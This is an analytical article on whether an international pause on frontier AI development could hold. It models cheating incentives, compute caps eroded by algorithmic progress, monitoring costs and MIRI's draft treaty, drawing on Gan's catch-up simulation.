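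The difference returns when firms can hide their capabilities. If rivals learn about a new model only after a fixed lag, when its developer deploys it, a firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before anyone reacts and keep it in the race that follows. At low risk, pacing is impossible with any lag, and at high risk it survives every lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate above the threshold, the paper's formula allows a lag of up to 0.61 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at 0.6. The units have no real-world length, but the comparison shows that parties who are less afraid of disaster need to see much more of each other's work.

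Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the lag could be shortened by outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Shorter lags make pacing possible in more cases but don't guarantee it, because racing is an equilibrium in this version of the model whatever the lag.

These results should be applied to countries with caution, because the players in the model are firms that maximise profit. Governments probably care more about relative position than firms do, which would put β closer to α. With β at 1.9, the lower boundary in the table falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one stays at 1.0. Pacing becomes possible at much lower risk, but racing remains possible over almost the same range. Governments would count lives lost as well as profits, which favours pacing. But neither firm in the model can win outright, and the hope of doing so may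 be what tempts a government to cheat.

### Does a pause fail because the contest must end?

Some critics of a pause argue that it is always a dominated choice, meaning that a country does better by continuing development, whatever its rival does. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if there will be time to retaliate. They argue that the race to superintelligence ends once a country's lead is large enough to reinforce itself, so a rational government will break the pause before its rival does. Since every government knows this, cooperation unravels from the end of the race back to the present.

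The threat of renewed racing can deter cheating even if the contest will almost surely end at some point. Suppose the contest has a 50% chance of ending each year for reasons that neither country controls, so it lasts two years on average. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the future still carries a weight of 0.45, which is more than the 0.32 needed to deter cheating. This assumes that a cheater gains nothing from being ahead when the contest ends.

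A known final date is more dangerous, because if both countries know that cooperation will be worthless after 2035, neither has a reason to comply in 2035. The threat to stop cooperating in 2035 is then empty, so neither has a reason to comply in 2034 either, and so on back to the present. Fearon thinks this effect matters little in practice, because it can disappear if, for example, the countries aren't sure they share the same view of the final date. A pause can also lead to something better than a race. With δ at 0.9, a country will comply even in the last year if it expects a payoff of at least 1.08 a year afterwards from having kept the agreement, compared with 1.0 from having broken it.

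The critics have a stronger argument when they say that the contest may end because a country chooses to win it. This corresponds to a high *h*, and with *h* at 1 the threat of racing fails. But a decisive system may also be the hardest to control. Suppose every breakout is decisive, but there is some chance, beyond any danger already counted in T, that the winner loses control after the first year and gets 0 from then on. With δ at 0.9, a chance of about 24% is enough to make compliance the better choice. The critics' argument therefore holds for governments that expect a decisive victory and think they can control what they build, but not for every government.

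A related argument for advancing starts from the premise that nobody can estimate these chances. On this argument, a country should make the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the country gets and what it could have got. But in the running example with δ at 0.9, that choice is to comply. A country that complies has the most regret if a decisive breakout was available, and it then loses 0.7 a year. A country that breaks out has the most regret if the breakout was not decisive and the rival would have kept the agreement. It then averages 1.22 a year instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.28. Breaking out has the smaller worst-case regret only if a decisive victory is worth more than about 3.8 a year, or 4.8 if the breakout might also end in the catastrophe just described. Since the rule uses only the worst cases, the answer depends on how much a government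 thinks it could win or lose.

A pause may still be hardest to sustain near its end. If safety research succeeds, both a breakout and a race become less frightening, so T and R rise together. In the first table, that raised the required weight from 0.32 to 0.83. The parties could respond by raising the limit as safety improves, as the firms do when they pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which would make compliance more valuable too. If C rose from 2.5 to 3.5 alongside the higher T and R, the required weight would fall back to 0.50.

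## What do falling training costs and faster research do to a cap?

A limit on training compute loosens even if the parties never change it, because training methods improve. A cap that both governments considered safe when they signed may permit a dangerous system a few years later, and a country that wants to break it will need fewer hidden chips.

### Why count operations instead of capability?

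Compute is only a proxy for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly. They settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance.

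*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a cap on compute, partly because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Regulators would still use broad capability tests to adjust the cap. They would lower it when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model, keeping a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

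Besides algorithmic progress, other developments weaken a cap on training compute:

- Better chips don't change the number of operations that a capability requires, but they reduce the money and electricity it takes to perform them, which makes a secret cluster easier to pay for and to hide.
- Post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on large datasets, can add a lot of capability for little compute. Estimates that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects put the value of a single post-training innovation at usually 5 to 30 times more training compute.
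- Reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer when somebody uses them. A cap on training doesn't count those operations at all.

### What happens to a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Suppose the parties ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10<sup>24</sup>/*a<sup>t</sup>* operations produces the same capability as a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations did at the start. To hold permitted capability constant, the parties have to lower the cap by a factor of *a<sup>t</sup>*.

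The table shows the situation after three years. The chip figures are for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and use Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about its speed. The last two columns show what it takes to train a system as capable as the original cap allowed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>24</sup> | 130 | 2 years |
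| 3 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> (27-fold lower) | 5 | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> (216-fold lower) | 1 | 3.4 days |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> (about 4,100-fold lower) | 1, for three days | 4 hours |

Lowering the cap keeps legal systems at the same level of capability, but illegal training runs still fit on smaller clusters every year, so inspectors have to look for smaller clusters too. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if this continued until a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

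### From hidden chips to payoffs

In the running example, the shrinking cluster mainly affects *q*, the chance of detecting a breakout in time. Suppose a breakout using today's methods takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 13,000 H100s running for 90 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. As an illustration, suppose the chance of detection is 80% for 10,000 chips and falls by 30 percentage points with each tenfold reduction, to 50% for 1,000 and 20% for 100.

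Cheating becomes worthwhile when *q* falls below 32%, which happens at about 250 chips on this scale. If a lead also becomes more valuable, raising T from 3.2 to 4.0, deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection and fails at 1,000 chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Deterrence lasts (T = 3.2) | Deterrence lasts (T = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
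| 16 times | 1.4 years | 11 months |

Inspectors would also have less time to respond. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would at first need more than three years to complete the forbidden run, but after two years of sixfold annual gains it would need only 32 days. If inspectors took six months to find such a cluster, they would at first be early enough to stop the run, but two years later it would have finished months before they found it.

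### How fast is efficiency improving?

For some time the standard figure was a threefold gain per year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers only initial training from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are higher but vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much capability comes from compute alone, they compared Meta's Llama models within families that share a training recipe but differ in size. They attributed the remaining improvement among the most capable models to better methods, with a central estimate of a sixfold gain per year.

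That number depends heavily on three model families with four models each. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to ninefold. On the paper's scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come without any growth in training compute. So a freeze on the size of training runs might remove only about half of the progress, although the 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

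MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing AI capability falls. Its author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. For each capability level, he fitted a trend line over time to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year, and the median implies a factor of 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

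Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, considers the method unreliable. The slopes for individual capability levels range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Shah also points out that developers may have trained later models to do well on these particular tests, and that reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Scher reran the analysis without two models that Shah suspected of driving the result. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah then withdrew that objection, and he agrees that 3 is too low for this kind of catching up.

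In its later newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. The writer, who worked on both papers led by Ho, describes the evidence as shoddy but thinks several different methods are unlikely to point to rapid gains by coincidence.

Which rate fits an agreement depends on where the cap lies. If stronger systems already exist, as they would under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, Scher's faster rate is the relevant one, because a cheater can copy known methods and train on the output of those systems. An early experiment with the second technique, called distillation, kept 97% of a model's capabilities using 3% of the compute. The slower rates fit better if a cheater wants to go beyond anything yet built, because there is nobody to copy.

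### Would methods improve as fast during a pause?

All of these rates come from an open race in which training runs grew quickly, and much of the measured progress may have depended on that growth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by comparing a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolating the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of this came from two innovations whose value grows with scale. If developers could no longer scale up, they would stop getting such gains and would find it harder to recognise new ideas that work only in large models.

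The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports part of the argument. It reports a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute to get capability. In the alternative model, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality matches the available compute, and further gains require more compute. The paper also offers the rival explanation for Gundlach's result that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models. Under a cap, they would look for methods that suit small models, but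 nobody knows how many exist.

Evidence also suggests that a cap alone would slow research only a little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Rates of progress measured during the race are therefore probably too high for a pause that also restricts experiments and research, but they may be about right for one that restricts only large training runs. In the earlier example, slowing progress to 1.5 times a year would extend deterrence from 3.6 years to almost ten.

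### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose limiting chips, training and research together so that a cap weakens more slowly. The United States and China would lead a coalition and initially form its Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would run the system day to day. The proposal's numbers are their best guesses, which they expect to be revised after further study.

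| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Only with approved methods, after inspectors from both the United States and China consent |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

The post-training limit is mainly meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and many of these are freely available. Governments cannot recall the freely available ones, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

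Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Smaller clusters could remain unmonitored because they would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. As the first table showed, that reasoning holds only if training methods do not improve.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover training spread across many small sites, alternatives to machine learning and the design of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would continue. To check compliance, the two countries would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible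 because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

If methods improve anyway, the Director-General can tighten the thresholds at once when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where each member has a veto, approves it. If efficiency triples every year, the cap has to fall by almost 9% a month to keep permitted capability constant. An impasse in the earlier bargaining examples left the parties with their existing terms, but here a fixed cap permits more capability as methods improve, so a country that wants a looser agreement can get one by blocking every change.

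### Is banning research worth the cost?

Scher and colleagues call the research ban controversial and say they are not excited about it, but they defend it by arguing that, even at a threefold yearly gain, verification could work for only a few years without draconian measures. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold gain, equal to about two years of progress, and a similar jump could ruin a verification regime with little warning.

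Research is harder to detect than chips, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A ban on research also deprives complying countries of something valuable. Suppose it lowers C from 2.5 to 2.0. Deterrence then requires a 55% chance of detection, so it fails once a breakout fits on about 1,400 chips instead of 250. If the ban slows progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, deterrence lasts 5.5 years, compared with 3.6 without the ban. If it slows progress only to a factor of 2, deterrence lasts 3.2 years, less than without the ban. With these illustrative numbers, the ban prolongs deterrence only if it holds progress below a factor of about 1.85 a year.

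Others object that the draft leaves too many chips intact. A country that openly left the agreement could switch its data centres to forbidden training. If everyone had destroyed their chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time to preserve the economic value of existing AI. They rely on strong verification and on governments' willingness to enforce the rules, but that willingness is not assured in an agreement between rivals.

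Another criticism is that the halt could be much shorter, because AI systems could do years of safety research in a few months. The drafters reply that this might work, but that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be unsafe to rely on. They want a halt that could last decades, which addresses their safety concern but gives falling training costs and faster research more time to weaken the cap.

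They also concede that the draft depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute, and that reasoning models are an early sign that this is changing. In 2025 they thought the draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. More than a year later, no government has adopted it, and any delay makes it less likely to be sufficient.

### When AI does the research

AI that can do AI research would allow a faster breakout even without a large forbidden training run. A country could run existing models in its declared data centres, supposedly for ordinary work, and have them search for better training methods. It could then use those methods on a small hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to verify what an existing model is working on than to verify that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems were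 not obviously capable enough for this to matter. In November 2026 Pachocki warned that AI could start to compound its own progress as soon as 2027, which suggests that an agreement can no longer rely on that judgement.

How serious this problem could become depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems that do research improve AI software, which makes those systems better at research. If the loop accelerates, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite limits on hardware.

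In economic models of this loop, the outcome depends on the returns to research, *r*. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement provides more than enough extra research effort for the next, and the loop dies out if *r* is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Many of them are based on efficiency improving only threefold a year, and a higher figure would raise *r*. But they also attribute gains to research that may have come from larger training runs, and excluding those gains would lower *r*.

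The main evidence against a sustained acceleration is this dependence on compute. A thousand automated researchers may produce many ideas, but someone still has to test the promising ones at scale, and the best may work only in models larger than the cap allows. A writer at Epoch AI now thinks explosive progress is less likely than before, but still gives a roughly 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 13,000 H100s in January would need only one by December. The compute argument is also weaker if most gains come from better data, which automated researchers might produce without large training runs.

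A 15% chance of such a leap can be enough to undo an agreement if the leap would make a breakout decisive. The threat of renewed racing would still deter cheating with the original payoffs, but not in the earlier example where T had risen to 5 and R to 2.

Governments might not notice the acceleration in time. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a method based on test scores detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without acceleration. The method needs published test results, which a secret programme would not provide.

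### How cheaper training can help an agreement

Better methods also benefit countries that comply. If the parties leave the cap unchanged, the permitted systems improve every year, and C rises. A year of progress at fixed compute equals about half the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

Whether this strengthens the agreement depends on which payoffs rise most. If C, T and R all rise by 0.3, the required chance of detection stays at 32%. But for much ordinary work, such as translation or routine programming, a small permitted model may soon do almost as well as a forbidden one. If C therefore rises by 0.3 while T and R rise by only 0.1, the required chance of detection falls to 23%, and inspectors can deter a breakout until one needs only about 120 chips, instead of 250.

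Lower running costs would have a similar effect without making any model more capable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the price of a given test performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would give up some of this benefit, because the commentary extends the research ban to methods for running models and the text covers more efficient chips. They could recover part of it by adding methods to the approved list once they judged them safe.

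But the parties cannot keep the cap fixed forever. If a dangerous system takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> starts with a hundredfold margin. If training efficiency grows threefold each year, developers could legally train such a system after 4.2 years, and if it grows sixfold, after 2.6 years. The parties could instead lower the cap more slowly than methods improve, so that legal systems get somewhat better each year while using up only part of the margin.

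## How long can a pause hold while computing power keeps growing?

If two countries stop improving their AI systems but keep building data centres, a longer pause can leave each less time to react to cheating, even if the gap between their systems is unchanged. A country that starts cheating in the second year has more chips for secret research than one that starts in the first, so it takes less time to catch up with a rival that is still complying.

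Gan calls the length of time a pause can hold the agreement's "clock". To estimate it, Gan simulates how quickly a cheating follower would catch up with a leader that has stopped, then uses the result in the game that supplied the running example. With the baseline inputs, the two countries could voluntarily keep up a pause until month 18.9. Because these inputs are illustrative, the factors that change the date matter more than the date itself.

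### Where the four payoffs come from

In Gan's game, surviving is worth 1 to each country and full control over AI is worth another 4. Each country gets half of that control if both pause or both race, and a country whose breakout goes unanswered gets all of it. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

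- C = (1 − 0.1)(1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = (1 − 0.2)(1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = (1 − 0.4)(1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country gains 1.5 by joining, 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from what it saves by not racing. Even a government that saw no danger in AI would therefore gain something from a pause, but it would also be much more tempted to cheat. With all three probabilities at zero, the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout rises from 32% to 70%.

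### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then either pauses or secretly advances. Inspectors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they discover it within the response window, *w*, both countries return to the race.

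The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so the detection chance *q* from the earlier examples equals 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Putting this into the condition *q* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) and solving for *m* gives the lowest rate that deters cheating:

*m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w*.

With the payoffs used so far, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, which gives them the same 32% chance as before of discovering a breakout in time.

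The other limit comes from the participation condition. If a unit of monitoring costs each country η, that condition requires

*m* ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, and neither country will then accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. A shorter window raises the minimum rate needed to deter cheating but doesn't change the maximum the countries will accept. The two rates are equal at a window of 6.89 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter than that, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but at least one country would rather race than accept it.

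Monitoring can be enough to deter a breakout without reliably preventing one. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring the countries would pay for, it would have a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost each country 5.2, about twice the value of cooperation before costs. The pause therefore offers little protection against a leader who miscalculates or enjoys taking risks.

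### Why a follower needs a year to close a six-month gap

Gan bases the response window on *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project. The post estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States in AI capability but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses six months and 12 months. Both of the post's estimates are judgements, published in a set of proposals that the group worked out in about a week.

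The two figures differ because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. It can read the leader's publications, steal its methods or train on the output of its models. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

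ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

A follower that is six months behind and owes 80% of its speed to copying would close 69% of the gap in the first six months after the leader stops, and the rest in the next six. A follower equally far behind that copied nothing would keep a steady speed and need only six months to catch up.

In Gan's simulation, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, and the speed of research rises with its square root. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power, and the follower can do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because more chips don't speed up copying.

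| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Even at the start, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation. By month 18, the pause is worth barely more than the 1.0 each country would get from a race, and the catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9.

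Inspectors who find every breakout within ten months are therefore fast enough when the pause begins but too slow a year later.

### What moves the date

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold through month 31.8. After that, a cheater would no longer have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and could not start the pause.

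Support also ends much earlier, at month 10.9, if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme after an alarm brings the date forward just as much. The assumed speed of AI progress has little effect. Gan supposes that developers racing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Doubling that to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

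The payoffs matter more than any of these. The table assumes that the payoff shifts considered at the start affect both countries at once, and applies them to Gan's two limits and catch-up times. The dates are approximate.

| Payoffs | Window needed | Support ends | Window needed at half the monitoring cost | Support ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.9 months | Month 19 | 3.4 months | Month 32 |
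| T rises from 3.2 to 4.0 | 12.5 months | Cannot start | 6.2 months | Month 22 |
| R rises from 1.0 to 1.6 | 17.3 months | Cannot start | 8.6 months | Month 12 |
| C falls from 2.5 to 2.0 | 21.3 months | Cannot start | 10.6 months | Month 5 |

At Gan's monitoring cost, each of these shifts rules out a voluntary pause from the first day. A change in R or C is the most damaging because it affects both limits.

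### Why near equals have less time

A follower that matches the leader in computing power but is still six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause, since a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

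If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day it cheats, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If it takes as much progress as a developer racing at full speed makes in its first 12 months, support for the pause lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, a pause cannot start.

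An agreement can itself make the countries more alike. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes AI Futures Project's plan for this. Under the plan, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China has also caught up in methods by then because all research is public. Forethought mainly fears that China would win a later race. On Gan's account, the narrowing gap might also make such a race more likely by shortening the response window.

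A wider gap in capability gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also leave the follower with less reason to comply. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the leader would end up with 60% of the control over AI after a race. The follower then gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, and support for the pause ends at month 2.9. The payment of 0.12 that would equalise the two sides' gains delays this until about month 11. Gan's model treats response time and the follower's incentives separately, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

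### Doing the same safety research

The parties can make a pause hold longer by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and verifying that they do. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the follower matched the leader's rate for as long as both complied, the simulated chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan applies the same percentage cut to the game's 10% risk, lowering it to 6.8%. This raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, while the other three payoffs stay the same because the commitment ends if either country cheats. The critical window therefore shrinks to 5.44 months, and support lasts until month 25.5. Verifying the safety research may make monitoring more expensive, but support still lasts longer than it would without the research as long as monitoring's unit cost rises by less than 27%.

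The size of this benefit depends on how one applies the simulated result to the game. Gan finds that each percentage point off the game's risk adds about two months. Applying the same proportional cut as in the simulation lowers the game's risk by 3.2 points, which adds about six and a half months. But the simulated risk fell by only 0.7 points, and a 0.7-point reduction in the game would add about a month and a half.

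### Too little fear or too much

The 10% and 40% risks in the game are much milder than those in the scenario behind the simulation, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3%. With those figures, the threat to resume racing is not credible at first.

A country that discovers a breakout could restart development and recover half the control over AI, worth 2, but it would have only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy it. The recovered control is therefore worth 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 the country would spend on development, so it prefers to wait and let its rival win. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. With the running example's other values unchanged, the threat to restart is believable only while the risk from a race is below about 53%.

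Gan finds that the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. Safety research also helps end this period, because it makes both breaking out and racing safer and therefore worth more. Meanwhile, the time available to respond keeps shrinking.

A lower risk doesn't solve the problem. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat to resume it is believable from the start, but countries gain so little from cooperating that their support ends after 0.1 months, or after 5.3 months if the monitoring cost is halved. For a pause to hold, governments have to fear a race enough to keep cooperating, but not so much that they would surrender rather than resume it.

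These simulated risks also depend on whether the second country's programme remains dangerous after the first country succeeds. In the baseline, Gan assumes that it does not, and a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk from 80% to about 7%. If both programmes instead run to completion, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

### Does being overtaken settle anything?

A pause can no longer hold once a follower can cheat and overtake the leader before adequate monitoring would catch it. This matters only if overtaking gives the follower a lasting advantage. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for all 36 months. But the follower then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

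A breakout gains the follower something decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before the leader recovered. If only finishing first counts, the leader's temptation to cheat determines how long the pause can last. Gan does not simulate that temptation in the main example and instead gives the follower 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

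A cheater could plausibly run a secret programme of the size that Gan assumes, even with inspectors watching its declared chips. In the simulation, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader could match it with about 0.9% of its own computing power. Using Forethought's figures for the American share, that would be between 0.3% and 0.7% of the world total. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5%. The assumed breakout is therefore about as large as the plan's authors think possible, though their figure is a judgement too.

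### A pause that both sides expect to fail

Gan solves the game separately for each review date. At month 12, Gan keeps C at 2.5, which assumes that the countries will complete the pause. But if both can work out that support will end in month 19, complying in month 12 is worth less than 2.5. A fall to 2.2 would be enough to rule out the pause from the start, because the countries would then need a window of 13.6 months. Gan points out, however, that the prospect of renewals could also make the pause easier to keep.

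Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium on every date, so the pause may fail from lack of trust before month 18.9. With the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout, cheating and complying are worth the same to a country that is certain its rival will comply, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. If the countries instead spend all they gain from cooperation on monitoring, each must be at least 36% sure that the other will comply to prefer complying itself at the start, 65% sure at month 12 and 94% sure at month 18.

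Most of the other simplifications make the agreement look more stable. The inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. Gan also leaves out discounting and the chance of a catastrophe before the period ends, both of which would make late discovery a weaker deterrent to cheating.

### How fast chips accumulate

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. The plan that the model is meant to test has slower growth during its pause from 2035 to 2040. According to Forethought, computing power in the plan grows about fivefold a year until 2033, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Growth may slow even without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts this because returns are uncertain and larger projects take longer to complete.

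In Gan's test with faster growth, the date moved roughly in proportion to the doubling time. If the same holds for slower growth, a pause could last about three years if computing power doubles every year, and well beyond the planned five years if it grows by a factor of 1.3 a year.

Better training methods would make support for the pause end even sooner. If training efficiency tripled each year despite the pause, the combined effect with Gan's growth in chips would be about the same as computing power doubling every 3.3 months, and support would end around month 12. Forethought also points to a stock of unused methods. Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms and regulators ban the ones they judge too dangerous, so a cheater could adopt all the banned ones at once.

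Gan's square-root assumption may also be too cautious. It implies that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, but Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the same increase would make the most dangerous phase of AI progress about five times as fast. On that estimate, research capacity would grow about 40% faster during the pause than Gan assumes.

### Limiting the chips as well

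In all of Gan's variations, countries that have some time to respond at the start have less by month 24, although the timing of the decline varies. This happens even if the gap between their systems looks the same, so an agreement that tracks only that gap will miss the danger. The need for monitoring is also greater between near equals in all the cases where Gan narrows the gap in computing power. Both results arise because chips accumulate while systems stand still.

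If computing power stopped growing and methods did not improve, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Forethought favours banning new chips and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends letting chips accumulate because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas, so progress that comes from chips is less likely to reach secret projects. It also argues that with plenty of computing power, developers can use methods that are less efficient but safer. The post acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, the extra chips could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown would have. It cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

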